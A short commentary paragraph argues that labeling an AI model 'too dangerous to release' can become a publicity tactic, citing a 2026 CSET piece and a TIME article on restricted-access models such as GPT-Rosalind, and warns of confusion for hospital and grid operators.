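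Labeling a model too dangerous to release can be good publicity even when the warning is true, and that may give other companies a reason to do the same. In April CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) noted a TIME article on the spread of restricted access, which also covered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. If this label comes to impress customers and investors, developers will be tempted to use it freely or even compete for it. People responsible for hospitals and power grids would then have to sort real warnings from advertisements, and rivals might hurry to match a capability that its developer had exaggerated.
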